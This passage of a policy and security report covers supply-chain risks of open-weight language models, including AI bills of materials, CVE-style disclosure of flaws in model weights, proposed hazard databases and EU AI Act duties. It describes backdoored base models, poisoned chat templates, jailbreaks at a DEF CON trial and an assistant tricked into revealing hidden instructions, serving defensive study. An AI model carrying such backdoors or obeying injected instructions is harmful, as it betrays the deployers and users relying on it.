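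Language models may recover some of what simpler tools miss. In *AIGen*, Pepe and D'Amici (2026) combine fixed rules with a language model to write SPDX inventories, and note that practical tools for that format are still scarce. A language model that reads free text could find an intended use under an unusual heading. But if it guessed the base model wrongly, the officer might block the wrong application and leave the affected one running. Each entry should record whether it came from the files, the card or a guess.

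The fullest inventories come from software that records training as it happens. *AIBoMGen* (Erfan et al., 2026) proposes a system that logs the datasets, software environment and file hashes during training and signs the result. If the firm used such a system, it could not forget to name the laboratory's model, because the software would have recorded which weights the firm loaded. This is much better evidence than a form somebody fills in afterwards. However, it cannot help with the millions of models already trained, and a malicious publisher would not use it.

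*AIBoMGen* also identifies upkeep as a barrier to adoption, since someone has to revise an inventory whenever the software changes. This is a strong reason to prefer generated inventories, even incomplete ones. A list compiled by hand last spring would not include the model that the clinic installed in June.

### Official guidance

Governments have begun to describe what an AIBOM should contain. In 2023 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, stated that SBOMs should cover AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The most detailed guidance came in May 2026 from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies. The group worked with the European Commission on the guidance, which is voluntary.

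The group sorts its minimum elements into seven clusters: the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The models cluster has 13 elements, including an identifier, a version, a producer and a hash. Under security properties, the producer describes defences, such as controls against prompt injection, and links to a database of known vulnerabilities.

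Base models get surprisingly little attention. The working group includes lineage in the "model description", along with capabilities, limitations and software dependencies. It usefully gives fine-tuning and distillation as examples, but a paragraph of prose is hard to search reliably. A separate element records when one software component is "largely derived" from another. Tool makers could use it for models, although the group doesn't tell them to. Datasets have their own element for derivation, and models should have one too.

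The working group also tells the inventory's author to write "unknown" for the version if the producer gives none, and for the hash if the author cannot get the file. It gives no such instruction for lineage, where an unexplained blank does the most harm.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency published in July with partners from many countries, updates the general list for all software. The G7 group intends its elements to supplement such a list. The hospital group would therefore need the general elements to find a faulty version of llama.cpp and the AI elements to find the laboratory's model. The G7 group accepts that an inventory alone is not enough and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

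### Automatic checks before deployment

Sidhpurwala and colleagues, engineers at Red Hat, propose making that connection with tools that many companies already have. These companies package an application and everything it needs into a container, and keep their containers in a registry. Other software can check a container against the company's rules before it runs. Under the proposal, publishers would store model cards and AIBOMs in the same standard format, called OCI, so that the registry keeps them with the model and existing tools can read them.

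If the hospital group did this, its deployment system would fetch the help desk's inventory and apply rules such as these:

- Refuse any model with `laboratory/chat-27b` at commit 8c1d04e among its ancestors.
- Refuse any model whose files do not match the hashes in its inventory.
- Refuse pickle files.
- Send any model with no declared ancestry to a person for review.

The officer could add the rule about the laboratory's model within minutes of the announcement, and it would apply to every later installation, even one by a colleague who had not heard the news. Finding applications that were already running requires a separate search, because the rule is checked only at deployment.

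The rules must check the content of each entry, not just its presence. A rule requiring a description for every model would have passed nearly all the inventories that Erfan and colleagues generated, though only 211 had a meaningful one. If the group merely required an entry for the base model, hurried publishers might write "N/A", so the deployment system should check that the entry names a real model and commit.

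An attacker can write a false inventory as easily as a false model card, so the group should generate its own inventory from the files where it can and accept other facts only from publishers it has reason to trust.

Red Hat's engineers present this as a direction for the industry but report no trial of it. It suits companies that already run their software in containers. Before the takeover, the clinic had one GGUF file on an office computer and no system to apply any rules. Its technician could still have kept a one-page list of the file's name, commit, hash and base model, and searched it by eye when the announcement came.

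## Reporting and tracking flaws in models

The hospital group's officer could search for the laboratory's model only because researchers had announced the backdoor. Software companies have an established process for turning the discovery of a flaw into an announcement that scanners can read. Parts of this process work for models, and several groups have proposed additions to cover what it misses.

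### The process for software

Suppose a researcher finds that a crafted file lets an attacker run code through llama.cpp. The flaw would usually go through five steps.

1. Report. The researcher tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to prepare a fix, often 90 days, before publishing. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, call this coordinated disclosure. The alternative is full disclosure, in which the researcher publishes everything at once.
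2. Number. A CVE numbering authority, which is often the software's own supplier, decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and gives it a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority closest to the product has first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body makes the decision and can have another authority issue the number.
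3. Score. Analysts rate the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 on a standard scale and classify the type of weakness.
4. Fix. The maintainers release a corrected version.
5. Announce. The authority publishes a record that names the affected product and, where possible, the fixed version. Scanners pick it up. Companies whose products contain llama.cpp can issue VEX statements to tell customers whether each product is affected.

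### When the flaw is in the weights

Suppose the researcher finds a backdoor in the clinic's copy of the model. It could have come from the laboratory, the firm or the volunteer, so the researcher may not know whom to tell. The volunteer may be reachable only through a public discussion page. Sidhpurwala and colleagues noted in 2024 that Hugging Face's function for reporting a model automatically opened a public discussion, so reports made that way could not be private. An embargo would also be hard to keep, because the laboratory would have to warn the publishers of perhaps hundreds of derivatives, and it would not know most of those publishers.

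The report is easier to check than one about a closed model. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users of closed services cannot see which version they have, and nobody can reproduce a problem after the company has changed the model. The clinic's model file does not change, so anyone with the same file and settings, including a referee who trusts neither side, can run the researcher's prompts years later.

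Assigning numbers to flaws requires deciding what counts as one flaw. The CVE rules give a single number to products that share vulnerable code and separate numbers to products that don't. An authority that is unsure whether products share the code should issue separate numbers. Until someone tests the models derived from a poisoned base model, nobody knows which still have the backdoor, so on a strict reading one act of poisoning could produce hundreds of numbers. Another rule favours a single number when it is unclear whether two issues can be fixed independently. One number for the base model, with a status for each derivative, would be much easier to use.

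The severity of a flaw is hard to score because the harm depends so much on the application. A trigger that makes the model give out a false telephone number hardly matters in a program that writes limericks, but it could be serious in a help desk. The score would also have to reflect how often the trigger works.

Models differ most from software in how flaws are fixed. Many people never update llama.cpp, but those who do get rid of the flaw. Correcting a base model does not correct its derivatives. The firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, the volunteer would have to quantise the result, and the clinic would have to download it. If any of them has lost interest, the fix never reaches the clinic. The laboratory can delete the old files from the hub, but not the copies on other people's computers. The CVE rules partly allow for this. A flaw can have a number without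 having a fix, and if the supplier no longer repairs the product, the record carries the tag "unsupported-when-assigned".

The firm and the clinic need to know the trigger to find out whether their copies are affected, but publishing it would also let anyone use the backdoor in every copy whose owner has not heard the news. Software researchers face a milder version of this problem. A published fix often shows attackers where the flaw was, but users can install the fix. The laboratory could first send the trigger privately to the publishers it can reach and publish it after a few weeks. That would leave the clinic exposed for longer, because nobody knows how to reach users like it.

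### Five hard cases

Red Hat distinguishes exploitable flaws that damage confidentiality, integrity or availability from unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The distinction is clear enough in theory, but real problems can be hard to classify.

The first case is a jailbreak, a request worded so that a model gives an answer it is supposed to refuse. Suppose the model's card contains Red Hat's sample entry, which says that the model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. A harmful answer is then to be expected, so it is not a hazard. It doesn't look like a vulnerability either. But Sidhpurwala and colleagues say confidentiality is also lost when a model's output can cause widespread damage and is not generally available to the public, so instructions for making a weapon might qualify as a vulnerability despite the card. Under the more restrictive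 CVE rules, an authority should not normally treat a way around an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability, and a model's refusals are surely imperfect.

A backdoor in the weights is easier to classify. Red Hat's engineers list poisoning and malicious changes to weights under loss of integrity, and the CVE rules let numbering authorities assign a CVE number to a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. An altered copy of the laboratory's model could therefore receive one. The same rules forbid numbers for general-purpose malicious code, which makes the Mir2k repositories harder to classify, because they were modified copies of legitimate models but their uploader meant them as malware from the start.

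A poisoned chat template could be treated as a vulnerability in the model file or in the platform that hosts or runs it. Hugging Face and LM Studio told Pillar Security in 2025 that such templates were not a vulnerability in their platforms. They had a point, since software that applies the template in a model file is working as intended. The file itself fits Red Hat's definition, because somebody has damaged its integrity by altering it to misdirect users. However, the CVE rules tell authorities to treat default settings with surprising or poorly documented security behaviour as vulnerabilities, and a hub page that displays a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one might meet that test. The distinction matters because a change to the platform could protect every user, whereas treating each file as the problem means finding and reporting them one by one.

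Fine-tuning that removes safeguards may be neither a vulnerability nor a hazard. An "uncensored" derivative behaves as described in its card, and its maker changed only their own copy. The firm's model is harder to classify. After harmless fine-tuning, it answered 31 of 200 harmful requests, compared with 4 for the base model. This is a hazard if the firm claims in the card that the model refuses such requests, but the same weights present no hazard if the firm reports the 31 answers there, because the behaviour is then expected.

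A code-writing model might produce insecure programs for 10% of ordinary requests but for 30% of requests that mention a certain country. Most people would call this pattern a hazard if it arose by accident in training, but if an attacker planted it, it is a backdoor and therefore a vulnerability. Users would see the same faulty programs either way, and perhaps nobody would ever learn the cause. An attacker who learned of an accidental pattern could still exploit it by looking for weak software in that country. Red Hat's definition of a vulnerability does not require intent, so the pattern should count as one whatever its origin.

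The CVE rules also weaken Red Hat's argument that only hazards emerge over time. Under those rules, changes in the world can create vulnerabilities too, for example when faster computers make an old encryption method unsafe. Separate teams may still be sensible because they need different expertise. Reporters, however, need a single form that covers what both teams require, and Red Hat's engineers accept that the two channels may have to combine their fields.

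### Whether weights should have CVE numbers

Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never be assigned CVEs. It divides the proposed CVEs for models into flaws in the surrounding software, supply-chain problems such as tampered files, and statistical behaviour such as memorised data or susceptibility to jailbreaks. Only the software flaws would normally get CVE numbers. The article compares a model to a database that answers every query it receives, and argues that an application is at fault if it passes on an attacker's query.

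Nvidia proposes two tests for whether a flaw in a model should get a CVE number. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the issue is specific to this model, so that a number would help users identify and fix it. A CVE for a model's susceptibility to jailbreaking would fail the second test, because all models are susceptible and the clinic could do nothing with the information.

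This is a good test, but more flaws pass it than Nvidia's conclusion suggests. A backdoor in one commit is specific, and the clinic can respond by using another model. Nvidia makes its one exception for such cases, but only when the poisoning is deliberate, and even then it often prefers supply-chain controls. The code-writing model above would pass the second test too, even if nobody had poisoned it. Nvidia also has commercial interests on both sides. It publishes models and has agreed to buy the main hub, but it also makes much of the software to which it would assign the numbers.

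Under CVE Program rules in force since 25 August 2026, an authority must not decide whether to issue a CVE number solely on the type of technology, including AI. If it cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should issue one. Flaws in model weights are therefore eligible in principle, provided they meet the program's ordinary definition of a vulnerability.

More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for January show that a working group was still trying to clarify the programme's position on AI. By October the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering problems such as unsafe model loading and prompt injection. The October minutes record the group's view that most issues arise in applications, not in models.

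CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer security centre, lists 29 CVEs under the weakness type for prompt injection. The true number of prompt injection CVEs is probably higher, because authorities can file such flaws under other types. The newest one listed, published on 11 November 2026, concerns a chat assistant in OpsTree REMS. Logged-in users could persuade the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. The record's summary names the program and its version, but not the language model behind the assistant.

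### Reports with statistical evidence

Many model failures will never meet the CVE definition under any interpretation. Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel process for these failures, called coordinated flaw disclosure. Under their definition of a flaw, which Red Hat later adopted for a hazard, a report has to show that the model's behaviour conflicts with its model card.

A flaw report usually has to show a pattern. People expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed message is of little use to its developer, but a reliable method of getting past the filter is worth reporting. Some errors are exceptions because a developer would consider even a single instance unacceptable. A report would therefore state whether the error is a one-off or systematic, explain which part of the model card it contradicts, and include the inputs and outputs.

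The developer first checks whether the samples support the report, then whether the behaviour is within scope and contrary to the stated intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report because the samples are biased. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the developer. Cattell and colleagues think a panel is necessary because developers have a reason to dismiss valid complaints, and a reporter with an agenda can pick the bad answers out of thousands of ordinary ones. After a report is accepted, the system keeps the samples and runs them again on later versions to check whether the flaw has returned.

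Organisers tried out the process in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants tested OLMo, a public model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a separate model meant to block harmful requests. The organisers had deliberately written a model card with claims no model could meet. Participants submitted 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 in bounties.

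Most reports went back to their authors at the first review, usually because they contained only one example of a known type of failure. The panel then offered $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for those. The early rejections and the later rule on jailbreaks frustrated one security engineer, but the $50 bounties helped. The engineer kept going, learned to demonstrate general failures, and left with $2,350. The trial suggests that people used to finding software bugs can learn to produce statistical evidence, at least with reviewers in the same room to help them. McGregor and colleagues doubt the event would have worked without that personal contact, and a small publisher could hardly provide it.

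The reports also revealed a mistake in the setup. When the blocking model detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal, and this made jailbreaks easier. Participants did not know about the setting, so they could not tell whether a flaw was in OLMo or in how the organisers had connected it. Anyone who reported a problem with the clinic's help desk would have the same difficulty.

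### One hazard, from report to published status

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose making coordinated flaw disclosure more like the CVE system. A neutral committee would give each accepted hazard a Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE) number and keep a public database. The name CFE comes from Cattell and colleagues. A second format, Hazards Exposure eXchange (HEX), would be the equivalent of VEX for hazards, stating which models and uses are affected. HEX was still an idea for further work when they published the proposal.

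An invented example shows how it might work for the firm's customer-service model. A consumer group suspects that the model treats customers differently based on their surnames. It writes 400 valid refund requests and submits each one twice, once with a surname common among immigrants and once with one common in the rest of the population. In 344 pairs, the model treats both customers alike. In 44, it refuses only the customer with the immigrant surname, and in 12, it refuses only the other customer.

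If surnames made no difference, the 56 unequal pairs should divide roughly in half. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 44 to 12, in either direction, is

2 × [C(56,0) + C(56,1) + … + C(56,12)] ÷ 2⁵⁶ ≈ 0.00002,

where C(56,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 56. That is about one chance in 48,000.

1. The group sends the firm its requests, the model's answers and the commit it tested. It quotes the card, which says the model drafts replies about orders, deliveries and refunds.
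2. The firm repeats the test and gets the same answers. It still rejects the report, because the group used only ten surnames and chose them itself. This is a fair objection, since the calculation shows that these surnames matter but says nothing about others.
3. The group appeals. The panel asks the firm to repeat the test with 200 surnames from its own customer records, which stay confidential. The gap is smaller, but still too large to put down to chance.
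4. The panel accepts the hazard. The committee numbers it CFE-2026-0417 and publishes an entry, and the firm issues an advisory that links to it.
5. The firm and others publish HEX statements about the models and applications they know.

| Model or application | HEX status | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's base model | Unaffected | The same test found no difference |
| Firm's model, commit 5e72b90 | Affected | Fine-tuning on past conversations introduced the hazard |
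| Firm's corrected model | Fixed | The firm retrained it on balanced examples |
| A shop's further fine-tune | Unaffected | `tuned_out`: the shop's own training removed the behaviour |
| Volunteer's 4-bit copy | Under investigation | Nobody has run the test |
| Clinic's help desk | Unaffected | `model_use_not_approved`: the clinic does not handle refunds |

The clinic's status is the most worrying entry in the table. The clinic's help desk never discusses refunds, so the reported hazard does not affect it. But a model that refuses refunds to people with certain surnames might also be less helpful when they ask for an appointment. If the status covers only the reported use, the clinic could be falsely reassured and skip a test it ought to run. "Under investigation" would be safer until the clinic has run that test.

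The volunteer's copy may stay under investigation forever if only publishers can supply a status. Anyone can download the file and run the same 800 requests, and the consumer group could have tested the copy this way in an afternoon. HEX should therefore accept signed statements from third parties too.

### Who decides what is in scope

The group could appeal only because the firm's card mentioned refunds. A report of a wrong dose would fail because the card excludes medical advice. A publisher could leave almost nothing to report by writing "for research only; no claims about any output" on the card, and a model without a card has no stated scope to violate. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that Meta's Llama 2 had an extensive card, whereas the card for Mistral's base model was too sparse for their process.

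They limit scope exclusions mainly to known problems that the developer has no intention or ability to resolve within the next year. Sidhpurwala and colleagues dropped the time limit, so an exclusion could last as long as the model does. Restoring the limit would at least make publishers review their exclusions from time to time.

Cattell and colleagues also propose a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, whether or not the developer intended it. They suggest a threshold such as a percentage of users or a number of deployments. Companies that run their own models can count both, but the firm doesn't know what people do with the files they download. One clinic would not meet any reasonable threshold either. If a use does become common, the panel could recommend changing the card. It could also decide that a harm outside the scope deserves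 publicity.

McGregor and colleagues, however, partly defend narrow scopes. During the DEF CON trial, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The card could be read as supporting that use, so the panel changed it to exclude legal advice. The developers thus answered a valid report by narrowing the scope. McGregor and colleagues expect this to prevent harm to responsible users, though they did not measure it. They suggest that developers list supported uses alongside such exclusions, so that users can assume everything else is unsupported. Such a narrow card would be honest, and the clinic would learn from it that it needs a different model. The firm would also lose some customers, which is a reason not to narrow the scope too far.

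That pressure works only on publishers who want customers, and only if the customers read the card. A better remedy is to separate two decisions that Red Hat's workflow combines. The first is whether the behaviour exists and can cause harm, which depends on evidence. The second is whether the publisher has to act, where the scope is relevant. The database could then publish the wrong dose as a confirmed hazard with the status "outside stated scope", and another clinic would find it. The panel should also judge each report against the card that was in place when the reporter ran the test. Otherwise, a publisher could exclude the use after receiving the complaint.

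The CVE system already works somewhat like this. Its definition of a vulnerability covers violations of an explicit or implicit security policy, so a flaw can count even if the supplier has not stated a policy against it. When a supplier and a reporter cannot agree, the record can stay public with the tag "disputed" and an explanation. At the CVE Board's October 2025 meeting, some members saw value in leaving both views on the record for users to weigh, while others wanted a group with several perspectives to make the final decision. Showing both views seems more realistic for hazards, because reasonable people disagree about what is harmful.

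### What exists in late 2026

No committee appears to issue CFE numbers, and no HEX format appears to be in use. The most developed new tool, a working prototype presented in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), deals with an earlier step, getting a report to the right people. The paper also surveys 12 reporting systems. It follows a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on third-party flaw disclosure, which called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and shared channels for passing reports between developers.

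The existing reporting systems asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each company, and there was little sign that the companies shared reports with one another. Many researchers did not know which reporting channels existed.

FLARE-AI takes reports of vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents through one form with six required fields. The form first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether somebody could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If a report involves such material, the system takes it no further, because possessing the evidence may be illegal, and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. For other reports, it produces a machine-readable file that the reporter can keep or send to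 developers, security agencies and incident databases. Organisations including Hugging Face and CERT, a long-established coordinator of software vulnerabilities, helped to design the tool, and several partners have committed to connecting their systems. Longpre and colleagues had 49 experts comment on the design but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

For public models, the main gap is how to handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which is left to future work. A report about the laboratory's model would reach the laboratory, but not the firm, the volunteer or the clinic. A hub could close some of this gap by sending a notice to every repository whose `base_model` line leads back to the affected model.

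More reports will not help if reviewers cannot keep up with them. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how the programming project curl permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026, HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty because the volume of reports had overwhelmed its reviewers. More than 700 people registered for a CVE Program forum on AI-assisted discovery that July, and the *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026* (2026) mention concern about the growing number of reports. The problem could be worse for model flaw reports, since an AI system can easily produce thousands of prompts and answers. But a program can rerun those prompts on a public model and discard any report whose answers it cannot reproduce, so that people only have to judge the rest.

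### Security contacts

None of this works unless the person who finds a flaw can reach the publisher privately. Some large companies make this easy. Nvidia has a form and an email address for reporting vulnerabilities in any of its products. OpenAI, which released gpt-oss, publishes an address for questions about disclosure, has its own process for issuing CVE numbers, and may pay for reports submitted through its bounty programme. Google has a reporting programme for its AI systems. A company's general security address may not reach anyone responsible for an open-weight model it released two years ago, so the publisher should state in the model card whether the address covers that model.

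Small publishers are probably much harder to reach. Nobody seems to have counted how many model repositories give a private security contact, but ordinary open-source software offers a rough comparison. GitHub recommends that projects include a SECURITY.md file explaining how to report a vulnerability. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (Kanaji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found the file in only 7% of projects. Of the 521 public discussions about the file that the researchers read, 79.5% were requests to add it. Many of these requests came through a site that paid researchers for finding flaws, so the people making them may often have had something to report.

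The volunteer could add a contact address to the model card in a single line. Mitchell and colleagues asked for one in 2018, and a hub could require it at upload or offer a private message form for people who don't want to publish their email address. If the volunteer still never replies, only the hub can put a warning on the page where the clinic downloads the file.

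## What laws and official standards require

A volunteer who ignores a security report or gives no contact address is probably not breaking any law. Lawmakers wrote most existing rules for companies that train large models, and few apply to people who alter and republish those models. The relevant documents also differ in how legally binding they are.

- A binding duty comes from a law, and an authority can penalise whoever ignores it.
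- A code of practice is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it has met a binding duty.
- A technical standard describes how to do something. The word "shall" in a standard binds only those who claim to follow it, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.
- A purchasing condition binds suppliers who want a particular customer's business.

### The AI Act's duties for model providers

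The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally belongs in this group if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. If the laboratory in the running example trained its 27-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about

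6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is 24 times the threshold. Chae and colleagues describe the Act's risk disclosures as applying mainly to frontier models, above 10²⁵ operations. That is right for the duties concerning severe risks, but the documentation duties start with much smaller models.

A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out the provider's main duties.

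| What the provider must do | Who receives the information | Does it apply to exempt open-source models? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Document the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build the model into AI systems | No |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | No recipient specified | Yes |
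| Summarise the content used for training | The public | Yes |

The clinic would benefit most from the second duty because it builds the help desk itself. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents of that documentation, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture and licence, any acceptable use policy, the origin of the training data, and the versions of relevant software. The technician could use the software versions to choose which release of the loading library to use.

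The annex does not list test results, the base model, a hash or security testing. The laboratory would therefore have to give its refusal scores to officials who asked for them, but not necessarily to the clinic. However, Article 53 requires the documentation to give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A laboratory that knew its model often obeyed hidden instructions could hardly meet that requirement without disclosing this.

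### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), which is voluntary. Its Model Documentation Form specifies who receives each piece of information. Providers give business customers their part without being asked, but authorities must request theirs and state a reason.

| Entry in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
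|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models from which the provider made this one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact number of weights | Yes | No; a range | No; a range |

The entry for earlier models improves on Annex XII. Providers must give the version as well as the name, and those that started from scratch must write "N/A" rather than leave the entry blank. But the entry covers only earlier models that were modified or fine-tuned, not those that generated training examples or served as a teacher in distillation.

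The form entitles only officials, not companies, to the authenticity entry. This makes little sense for public models, because anyone who has the file can compute its hash. Without the entry, the clinic lacks the laboratory's confirmation that the hash is the right one. The code does encourage signatories to consider publishing more of the form.

Signatories must also publish contact details so that companies can request the information. If a company needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the provider must normally reply within 14 days. The provider must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. Those versions could settle disputes over what the provider claimed at the time somebody tested its model.

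The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, among them Google, Mistral, OpenAI and IBM. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta are not on the list. Soares also notes Meta's absence in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Those four companies made many of the base models that volunteers adapt. They have the same legal duties as the signatories but must show their compliance in another way.

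### The exemption for open models

The code's documentation measures do not apply to most models under a free and open-source licence, because Article 53(2) exempts their providers from the first two duties in the table above. To qualify, a provider must let everyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and usage.

The European Commission (2025) interprets these conditions fairly strictly in its guidelines on the Act. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires very large users to obtain a separate licence, as Meta's Llama licences do. Charging for access also ends the exemption, but selling optional support does not. Restrictions on use are harder to judge because one paragraph of the guidelines rules out almost all of them, while a later one allows proportionate restrictions where a use would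 put safety or fundamental rights at significant risk. A laboratory that added a short ban on dangerous uses to an open licence might therefore keep the exemption, but could not be certain.

An exempt provider still has to publish something like a short model card. Under the guidelines, usage information should cover at least the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, and what people need to build it into a system. This information could be more useful to the clinic than Annex XII because anyone can read it. But a vague sentence about limitations might be enough, and these conditions don't require test results.

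The exemption partly rests on the idea that an open model is already transparent. This argument is weak for the risks that concern the clinic, because nobody can see from published weights whether a model has a backdoor or how often it refuses harmful requests. The Commission similarly says that an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, which is why open providers must still publish a summary of it. The same reasoning would support requiring them to publish their test results. The other argument for the exemption, that paperwork could discourage useful research, is stronger for a university than for a company worth billions.

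Providers lose the exemption if their model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The laboratory would have had to train its model on about 62 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. It would then have to meet all four duties in the table, test the model against attacks, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It could not avoid these duties by arguing that its safeguards made the model safe.

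### Who is the provider after fine-tuning

The firm changed the laboratory's model and published the result under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, this makes it the new provider only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

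The firm is nowhere near this. It trained on 52,000 examples. If each has 500 tokens and the firm went through them three times, it used 78 million tokens. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so the firm's share is

78 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 1/190,000.

The firm would need to do about 64,000 times as much training to reach a third of the computing the laboratory used. If the firm could not find out or estimate that amount, the threshold would be a third of 10²³ operations, and its training would still fall short by a factor of about 2,600.

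The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether it has kept its safeguards. Guo and colleagues removed most of one model's refusals with only 100 harmless examples. The test therefore doesn't measure what the clinic needs to know, though a lawyer might argue that the guidelines concern capabilities and systemic risk, and that a model that refuses less has not gained any capabilities. The laboratory remains responsible for documenting its own model, but nobody has to document the firm's.

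The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". A company whose modification did meet it would have to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

The volunteer is even less likely to count as a provider, because quantisation involves little or no training. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free, and a hobbyist's upload is probably not commercial. Hugging Face isn't the provider either, because the guidelines treat a developer who uploads a model to another company's repository as the provider.

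### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models and order changes (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These models include Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which people still adapt.

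The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks. The summaries were a sensible place to start, because open-source providers must publish them too and anyone can check whether they exist.

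The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider. The clinic could use it if a provider withheld required documentation, but not to complain about the firm or the volunteer, who don't have to provide any.

### What publishers write about the Act

Publishers on Hugging Face rarely mention the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched about 4.2 million model, dataset and demonstration application cards, as well as discussions and change records, for mentions of the Act. They collected the cards in September 2026, just after enforcement began. Two people read every match and discarded the false ones, many of which came from "AIA", an abbreviation for the Act that is also the code for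 the Arosi language.

They found 1,394 cards that referred to the Act, or 0.033%. Of these, 1,012 belonged to models, about one in every 2,000 model cards. Most of those model cards (955) contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some publishers said their model complied, while others said users were responsible for following the law. A clinic could learn very little from these statements because, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude, they focus on who is responsible and not on how anyone complies.

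Only nine cards included a claim that all or part of the Act did not apply. This is surprisingly few, since most of the hub's three million models are probably small, or are derivatives whose makers have no obligations under Article 53. One publisher that made the claim misread the rules, treating 10²³ operations as a limit set by the Act. The figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, which allow exceptions both above and below it.

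The study doesn't measure how many publishers break the law. A laboratory could publish a good training summary without naming the Act, and the volunteer has no reason to mention it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues go further than their evidence when they call for immediate action to close a "large gap" in documented compliance. Measuring the actual gap would first require working out which publishers have obligations under the Act. They propose that hubs automatically check whether a repository needs compliance documentation and prompt its owner to add it, which would help identify those publishers.

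Users do not seem to be policing the rules either. The researchers found 41 discussions about the Act. Fifteen alleged a violation, but one person started ten of those, and other users reported that person for spam in three of them. In another discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, said they had deprecated the models partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. Documentation requirements can therefore lead a publisher to stop supporting an old model instead of documenting it.

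### The Cyber Resilience Act

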